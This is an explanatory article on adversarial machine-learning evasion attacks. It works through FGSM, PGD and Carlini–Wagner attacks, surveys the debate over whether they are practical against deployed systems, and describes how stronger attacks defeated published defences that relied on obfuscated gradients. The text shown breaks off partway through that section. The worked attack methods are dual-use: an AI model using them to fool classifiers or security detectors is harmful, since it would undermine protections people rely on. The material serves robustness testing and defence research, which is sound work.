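# Objections to adversarial machine learning research: real-time computation, access to model parameters and input injection

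## How an adversarial attack works and what it assumes

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. These attacks exploit the systems' reliance on statistical patterns learned from data, rather than ordinary software bugs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the attacks partly by when they happen. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model before the model goes into use, while in evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to the finished model without changing the model itself. The objections about computing time, model parameters and access to sensor data all concern evasion.

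In 2004, before the present generation of neural networks, researchers were already describing how to evade the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently found a general method for producing inputs that fool a classifier. Szegedy's group reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could alter a network's prediction. They named the altered images "adversarial examples", a term Ian Goodfellow coined. Goodfellow explains the timing in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) by recalling that, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that hardly anyone was interested in contrived mistakes.

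### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a long row of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Inception v3, a network that several early experiments attacked, takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. The network combines these numbers, layer by layer, with its parameters, which are numbers set during training. It then produces a score for each label, which researchers call a logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

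The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

A gradient lists, for each number in some set, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number alone increased slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, adjusting them to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, adjusting the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, and one backward pass through the network gives the rates for all 268,203 inputs together.

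### The constrained problem

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. The computation is essential because random noise does far less damage, even at a much larger magnitude, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

The attack also needs a limit on how much the input can change. Without one, the attacker could swap a picture of a stop sign for a picture of a cat, and the label would change but still be correct. The usual limit is a norm bound, which caps the size of the perturbation at a value written ε (epsilon). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ways to measure that size. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ bound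 of ε lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε.

With such a bound the attack becomes a well-defined optimisation problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their account:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, δ the perturbation and L the loss.

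The bound keeps the change small enough that experimenters can assume the altered image still shows the same thing and give it the original's label. Paying people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow calls this set-up a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but is not a model of real security problems.

The cheapest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

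x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and ignores its size. It adds ε to a pixel if increasing that pixel would raise the loss, and subtracts ε if increasing it would lower the loss.

### One step by hand

Take a classifier with four inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.5 and outputs "stop sign" if s is above zero. The standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into a probability.

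The image is x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7), and it does show a stop sign. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, the probability of "stop sign" is 60%, and the loss is 0.51. For this kind of classifier the gradient with respect to the input is each weight times −(1 − 0.60). With ε = 0.1, one FGSM step looks like this:

| Input | Weight | Old value | Gradient of the loss | Change | New value |
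|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.6 | −0.80 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0.4 | +0.40 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| x₄ | −2 | 0.7 | +0.80 | +0.1 | 0.8 |

The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.4. The probability of "stop sign" has dropped to 40%, the loss has risen to 0.91, and the answer is wrong. FGSM chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that none of the effects cancel. Dimming all four pixels by 0.1, a cruder change of the same size, lowers the score only to 0.2 because the effects of positive and negative weights partly cancel, and the classifier still gets it right.

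The score moved by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 8). Goodfellow and colleagues write this quantity as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Because the shift grows with n, tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. If a linear classifier had 268,203 inputs and weights averaging 0.002 in size, a thousandth of those above, changing every input by one brightness level in 255 would still shift the score by about 2.1.

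For a linear classifier of this kind, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the L∞ bound increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after one FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM is only an approximation when applied to them. Its inventors argued that deep networks are still linear enough for the same arithmetic to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behaved less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against that explanation. FGSM works on deep networks even if that explanation is wrong.

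### Stronger attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones and computes a fresh gradient before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value beyond the bound back to its edge. On the four-input classifier, PGD does no better than FGSM. The gradient's signs never change, so steps of 0.04 would bring the perturbation to 0.04, then 0.08, then the limit of 0.1, which is the same perturbation FGSM produced. In a deep network the signs change along the way, and recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack adjust its direction.

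Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This conjecture is a large part of why PGD became a standard test.

The Carlini–Wagner attack fixes the wrong label in advance and looks for the smallest change to the input that produces it. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while any other label's logit is higher than the chosen label's. A constant c sets the weight of the penalty. If c is too small, the label doesn't flip, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attack runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. In the four-input example, the smallest L2 change that brings the score down to zero is (−0.044, +0.022, −0.067,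 +0.044), with the largest change on the input with the largest weight.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. None of these formulas provides one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, a claim that a model is secure is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

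An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For instance, someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a secure building needs a targeted attack, because they must be identified as a person who is allowed in.

White-box and black-box attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but may be able to query the model, that is, send it inputs and observe the outputs. Usage varies, and Vassilev and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge and use "gray-box" for those who know the architecture but not the parameters. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black-box" for quite different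 degrees of access. Access to the parameters matters most in the dispute over practicality, since the exact gradient depends on them.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, the model and the source code. Evasion with a computed perturbation requires "testing data control", the ability to add perturbations to the inputs of a model in use. In a digital attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) defines it, the attacker supplies the altered image directly to the model. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene, the light or the lens so that the sensor records the perturbation.

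### The laboratory procedure

Most attack experiments follow much the same routine. An experimenter loads a trained network and stored, labelled images. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, used Inception v3 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For each image, a program runs the network forward, computes the loss against the correct label, backpropagates to the pixels, and adds ε times the sign of each pixel's gradient to that pixel's value. It then clips the values to the range 0 to 255, feeds the result back to the network and records the new label. Kurakin and colleagues tested bounds from 2 brightness levels upward, and even at the smallest bounds a single FGSM step halved the network's accuracy.

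Standard attacks assume unlimited time because they work on a stored image. FGSM needs little time, since it takes only one backward pass, but stronger attacks need much more. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they ran 20 rounds of the search for c with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one image, though 1,000 steps per round usually came close to the best result. Researchers ignore time partly on purpose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes successful attacks on seven published defences, holds that a defence adds no robustness by slowing the attacker from one second to ten. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) observes that the standard algorithms therefore optimise for success and small perturbations, with no limit on time.

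The attacker also needs the image before computing the perturbation. The four-input classifier is an exception because its gradient signs depend only on the weights and the correct label, so the attacker could use the same perturbation for every picture of a stop sign. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, but researchers have found universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that cause errors on most inputs.

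Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, written as θ in the FGSM formula. Someone who did not know the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 would have a one in sixteen chance of guessing all four signs. Carlini and Wagner state that their attacker has complete access to the network. Often the attacker also has access to any processing the system applies to an image before classifying it. If the system compresses each image as a JPEG, a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can run the real compression on the forward pass and treat it as having changed nothing when computing the gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, shows how to do this in a few lines of code. An attacker who lacks the parameters can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, one the attacker owns, and hope that it transfers to the target.

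Adding δ to x requires write access, because the program must overwrite the network's input values. In an experiment this takes one line of code, since the experimenter owns the computer. Carlini and colleagues call such direct access "a common, often implicit, assumption" of the research. The assumption fits well enough when the attacker uploads an image to a website, but much less well for a camera on a car, where the input comes from a sensor that belongs to somebody else. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in 2016 that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had let the attacker supply input directly to the model.

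Critics of the research dispute each assumption. They say that the attacker cannot compute the perturbation after the input arrives and before the model acts on it. They also say that the attacker does not have a deployed model's parameters and so cannot compute the gradient that the attack needs. Finally, they say that the attacker has no means of input injection, which is altering the data on their way from the sensor to the model.

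## The case that most published attacks are impractical

Critics tend to conflate three claims. The first is that nobody could carry out the attack outside a laboratory. The second is that a simpler attack exists, so even someone able to compute a perturbation would use that instead. The third is that researchers and companies should put their time and money elsewhere.

An attack that sticks a computed pattern to a stop sign could be impractical in three ways. It is infeasible if no printed pattern keeps working as light and distance change. If the pattern works but putting a bag over the sign works better, attackers have an easier option. Even if the pattern works best, so few people may want to crash cars this way that research on it is wasted effort. A successful road test would refute only the first objection.

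### Rules for a realistic attacker

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to papers that propose defences for security reasons but let the attacker make only small changes to a correctly classified input. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to invent FGSM, was one of the five authors.

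"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes attack and defence as a game whose rules a researcher should state, including the threat model and who moves first. The order matters because if the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect the resulting inputs and train a new model on them. If the defender commits first, the model must withstand whatever attackers later think of. In spam filtering the two sides take turns, but most defence papers assume a single round in which the defender goes first.

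For the inputs an attacker may submit, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules and look for a real situation that fits each:

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright detector |
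| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, which is the case closest to the laboratory set-up, and found no compelling example. People watching a pirated boxing match are on the pirate's side and will put up with heavy cropping or a filmed television screen. In other cases a subtle change helps because the attack may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker whose subtle version fails can still try an obvious one.

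The norm bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large perturbation under any of the usual norms.

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can simply knock the sign over, which works from every angle and in any light, whereas a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise to make and may not transfer to the car's model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues make similar arguments about other popular examples. A driver who perturbs a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only guarantees that a person will look at the photograph, whereas a spray that overexposes the plate would make it unreadable to that person too.

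In their simplest attack, the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. They also tried two crude attacks on the defence by Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best available for handwritten digits. Altering only the background pixels reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle took a median of six tries to cause an error and needed no access to the model's parameters. These changes are far larger than the defence was built to resist, so they don't refute its published results. However, they show that a defence designed for a norm bound gives little protection against an attacker who ignores that bound.

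These are arguments that easier attacks exist. They don't support the claim that attacks are infeasible, since a model that a random line can fool is easier to attack than the papers assume. The scenarios are also thought experiments, and Gilmer and colleagues themselves call them sketches. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raised a similar doubt about how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems, and noted that attackers have other methods. Neither paper could provide much information about what attackers actually do.

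### What attackers do to deployed systems

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses three case studies to examine whether most published attacks are impractical. Four of its six authors worked in industry.

The case study from Facebook describes what happens when a spammer tries to post a pornographic image with a link. An automation layer looks for bots and scripts, which blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. An access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen. Most of the malicious activity comes through such accounts. An activity layer checks how the account behaves, including how fast it acts and how it interacts with other users. The nudity detectors and hate-speech classifiers that researchers like to attack come last. A separate stage then picks the response, which may be a ban, a CAPTCHA or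 a waiting period, so a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The case study shows that beating one classifier isn't enough, but it gives no figures for how often spammers get through and doesn't establish how hard it would be to beat all the layers.

For the second case study, a security company opened the logs of its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise logos, page layouts and login forms. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most imitated web domains. Two of the authors went through about half of them, stopping once they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. What they found was mostly crude:

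- 25 pages changed the styling of the company's name, and 16 left the name out
- 23 blurred the logo, and 20 used cropping
- 6 disguised the login wording, with spellings such as "Passwrd"

Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how phishers made any particular page. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A page that fooled it completely would have passed as harmless and never reached an analyst, so the most skilful attackers could be missing.

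The third case is a 2021 contest described in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the code so that each page still looked the same in a browser but seven detectors rated it less than 10% likely to be phishing. Ties went to the team with the fewest queries. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

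The winners were two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who wrote on Securelist, the company's research blog, that they normally work on defense. They considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw how few the leader had needed. They relied on their knowledge of HTML instead. They finished on the last of the 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. The winning attack used the fewest queries, a common research measure of the resources an attack needs. Apruzzese and colleagues think it took far more human effort, although elapsed days are a rough guide to hours worked.

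Attackers did fool machine-learning systems in two of the three cases. Apruzzese and colleagues argue mainly that cheaper attacks exist, rather than that these attacks are infeasible. Their paper reproduces an exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that computing the perturbation is inexpensive, but building a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace is expensive. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio replied that his own work had aimed only to show that some designs were much less secure than others, not to get past a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men have a point, since Berlin had mass attacks in mind and researchers usually study subtle ones.

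Public incident records give some support to the view that most published attacks are impractical. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues found two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a later talk, Apruzzese (2023) said the search had turned up no real incident stemming from adversarial examples. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports 254 attacks from the same database, dated 2018 to 2024, but the search used keywords such as "attack", which would match attacks of every kind, so this figure does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding. The database also depends on press coverage, which would miss perturbations that nobody notices, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no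 such attacks occurred.

The well-documented incidents mostly concern the software around the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes several. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models. Loading one of these files could run the attacker's code on the developer's computer, and more turned up in early 2025. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton", the name of a genuine component of the PyTorch machine-learning software. The installation tool gave priority to the attackers' version, which then copied user names, system files and the contents of home directories.

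Ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system don't require gradients, and Smith and Ingram conclude that they are often more practical than mathematical ones. They cite RAND and a practitioner survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), for the view that academic attacks may fail in operation. But their comparison assumes the attacker already has "cyber access", which may be the hard part to get.

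### Infeasibility on the battlefield

The fullest argument for infeasibility is in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US Department of Defense by the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. It found that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the department's applications than academic research implies, because they demand a great deal of knowledge, the ways of delivering them are often infeasible, and other techniques are often cheaper and more effective. The last reason is a separate objection from infeasibility, namely that a cheaper attack exists.

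In its scenario, the US military (Blue) uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable asset belonging to the other side (Red). There is too much data for people to go through, so AI systems search it and human analysts check only what the systems flag. Red wants a false negative, because an object the systems miss never reaches an analyst. Zhang and colleagues assumed that Red would have to change the physical object or the signal it sends out, and they excluded attacks through Blue's computer networks.

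Their evidence for infeasibility comes mainly from drone trials, in which printed patterns that had worked on stored images lost their effect as the drone climbed. Their evidence about what attackers need to know about the model is weaker than their headline claim implies, since in their own test an attacker with no access to the model did almost as much damage as one with full access.

For the cheaper alternative they turned to sound. Software that recognises speakers identified people in Mandarin recordings 82% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues then altered the recordings in four ways:

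| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack here, an audio version of the image attack, adds faint, computed noise. Simply recording fewer samples per second did far more harm than the attack. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which a human listener would not notice, significantly reduced accuracy.

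The comparison is a little unfair to the computed attack. Carlini and Wagner designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it always could, with a reasonable amount of computing time. But they measured it against speaker recognition, which it was not designed to fool. The crude changes also left traces that Blue could detect by statistical analysis, while the computed noise was much harder to detect. So the table supports only the narrower conclusion that someone who just wants to hide a speaker's identity has simpler options.

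Zhang and colleagues call attacks of this sort "possible in theory but infeasible in most cases". They limit that judgement to attacks that hide things and leave out decoys that would flood Blue with false alarms. They also warn that the judgement may not hold for long. FAKEBOB, a newer audio attack, needs only queries to a model. It succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests with sound played through the air, although the loudspeaker and microphone were side by side in a quiet room. Their advice to the department includes keeping model parameters and training data secret, combining several kinds of sensor, and following the research.

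A similar argument is made about network intrusion detection, where software watches traffic for signs of a break-in. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) faults earlier reviews for overlooking models that keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also calls such attacks impractical, arguing that an outsider can neither see the detector's gradients nor query it. It adds that the numbers describing network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't easily change them as freely as pixels. Yet the same paper calls simple, blind changes to the traffic practical and trivially easy to generate, so its objection applies to attacks that need gradients and not to evasion in general.

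### Whether a robust model repays its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies should not yet pay for a model that resists attacks, even when the attacks are feasible. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model.

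They reduce the decision to a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of a normal model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. Every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on clean ones. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

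cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = Ap. With a normal model that is 95% accurate and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

The result in that example depends heavily on the equal costs. If an attacker's success costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation allows a loss of 8.7 points, and at a hundred times the cost it allows about 48. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. Their advice therefore depends on attacks being rare or fairly harmless, and they base the likelihoods of different attacks on their own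 judgement, not on counts.

Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical because anyone who knows that much about a company's systems probably has an easier way to do damage. For example, someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the medical record instead of altering the scan. They don't dismiss all attacks as infeasible, and they rate evasion with partial or minimal knowledge as realistic.

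Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks, drawn mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. For each, they asked whether the attacker had an easier route, whether success would have served any real purpose, whether ordinary security could have prevented it, and whether anyone had used the attack maliciously. A printed sticker on a hat can defeat face recognition, but it also makes it obvious that the wearer is hiding something. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have asked for fingerprints or in-person registration in that case, instead of a more robust model.

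The attack on the antivirus product Cylance was an exception. Anyone could obtain the product and study it at home, and outsiders who took it apart found pieces of text that made malicious files look harmless when added to them. Raff and colleagues saw robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies.

Raff and colleagues recommend a fuller procedure for organisations that offer attackers a high reward, supply models to others, or belong to or work for a government. Such an organisation should first list its models and the plausible attacks on each, then make the riskiest models more robust. It should also change the process around the model, for example by requiring customers to register or by retraining regularly. Checking a random sample of predictions by hand also helps with the calculation, because it puts an upper limit on p. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually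 become the easiest way in if companies improve only their ordinary security.

### Whether the research is misspent effort

Gilmer and colleagues came closest to saying that researchers working on defences have been wasting their time. They counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. Many defences also raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes the test set attack easier. They reproduced one comparison in which a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. They proposed that researchers either start from a realistic threat or present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning, without appealing to security. Goodfellow dissented in part within the paper, adding that such basic research may later matter for security.

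Apruzzese and colleagues complain more mildly about the balance of the field. They reviewed all 88 relevant papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers are already active. One in five experimented on a real machine-learning system, and 27% never mentioned economics. They don't fault any single paper on these grounds, and they accept that research may assume an attacker who knows everything. They ask that a threat model cover the whole system and estimate what an attack would cost both sides.

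Gilmer and colleagues objected to too many unrealistic defences, but the later paper *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) calls for more defence work. It counts the attack and defence papers cited in surveys of the field. One survey of inference privacy cites 45 attack papers and 6 defence papers, but the balance depends heavily on the topic. A survey of certified robustness, which concerns defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers.

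Raff and colleagues defend this research as science, because the attacks raise the basic question of what a model has learned. But they say it is not, by itself, a good way to make deployed systems safer.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies more directly. Its attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, tries many candidates and keeps the best. The paper suggests that an attacker could pick the candidates at random instead, without ever computing a gradient, and otherwise proceed in the same way. The paper assumes such an attacker, and random search would probably take more attempts, since gradients are good at finding the changes that matter. But if the suggestion is right, the fact that real attackers don't compute gradients is little evidence that they couldn't exploit the weaknesses gradients reveal.

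## The case for studying strong attackers anyway

Defenders of the research can agree with most of what critics say about today's attackers. Phishers blur logos, spammers use fake accounts, and very few of them compute gradients. But a company that tests its model only against these attackers won't learn how the model would perform against more skilled ones. The case for studying strong attackers is mainly about testing, and it starts with a rule from cryptography.

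### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a leaked key more easily than it can replace every machine whose secret design has leaked. Relying on a secret design is known as "security through obscurity". Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, arguing that whoever tests a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works, even in a black-box threat model.

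The principle does allow some secrets. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a good secret must be easy to replace after a leak, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A new random number drawn for each input meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows the correct output can recover the vector by subtraction.

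A model's parameters are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. Replacing them means retraining the model, which takes far more computation than generating a new cryptographic key, and the new parameters may not stop the attacker. Goodfellow shows two simple classifiers, trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s, that ended up with similar weights and would therefore have similar adversarial examples. An attacker who can query a model can also train a surrogate to imitate it. When a company sells a product with the model inside, as Cylance did, the attacker can reverse-engineer it on their own machine.

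Secret parameters can still have some value, even if they make a poor cryptographic key. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if they start training from different random values, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also accepts threat models with secret parameters, as long as the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model. So Kerckhoffs's principle rules out relying on a secret design, but it doesn't by itself justify giving every attacker the parameters.

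Fresh randomness is a less reliable secret than it looks, because an attacker can try again. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomised classifier with a 5% to 10% chance of misreading an unaltered digit each time it processed one. At 5%, someone who submits the same image twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) advises designers to avoid randomness whenever possible, partly for this reason.

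Companies that run large language models increasingly combine layers of defence with obscurity. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that this has clearly helped to protect users from harmful content. But they object that it prevents outsiders from testing the system rigorously, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent safety is real.

### A white-box attack as a measurement

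The better argument for the white-box attacker is that a tester needs one, whether or not such a person exists. The quantity to measure is robust accuracy, the share of N test images that the model f labels correctly under every perturbation within the bound:

R(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so one successful perturbation reduces an image's contribution to 0. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that checking a deep network exactly is an NP-complete problem, for which no fast general method is known. An attack can try only some of the possible perturbations. If it succeeds, the image is not robust, but if it fails, either the image is robust or the attack was too weak. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and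 a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

The four-input classifier, for example, gave the stop sign a score of 0.4. FGSM lowers that score by 8ε, so the classifier fails at ε = 0.05. Dimming every pixel equally lowers the score by only 2ε, so a tester who tried only dimming would report that the classifier withstands changes of up to 0.2, four times the true limit.

For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend running several different attacks and keeping the worst result for each image. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the images and a second fools it on the other half. Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but the model's robust accuracy is zero.

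Testers use the model's parameters because the exact gradient usually makes the search for inputs that fool the model much more effective. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but withstanding a poorly informed attacker doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a better-informed one.

A company may still not care how its model performs against an attacker it will never face. Carlini and colleagues answer that a model that fails under a norm bound will "almost certainly" fail in more realistic settings too, and Mangal and colleagues call norm-bounded robustness a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. That seems right when the attacker uploads an image file, but it is much less convincing when the attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign but can't change the sky above it. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the norm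 bound gives the attacker too much control over the input as well as too little freedom. If a model takes its input from a camera, failing a norm-bounded test shows that it has a weakness, but not that an attacker could exploit it.

### Defences that looked strong

The record of failed defences is probably the best evidence that testers need strong attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which are useless for finding adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

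Three of them illustrate this. The figures are for perturbations of about 8 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy its inventors reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
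| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding gives an attacker no useful gradient. The new attack ran the real encoding on the forward pass and used a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

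Random resizing and padding gives the network a slightly different version of the image each time, so the gradient for one version is often unhelpful for attacking the next. The defense's inventors had called an attack on a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over many random versions, a method called expectation over transformation.

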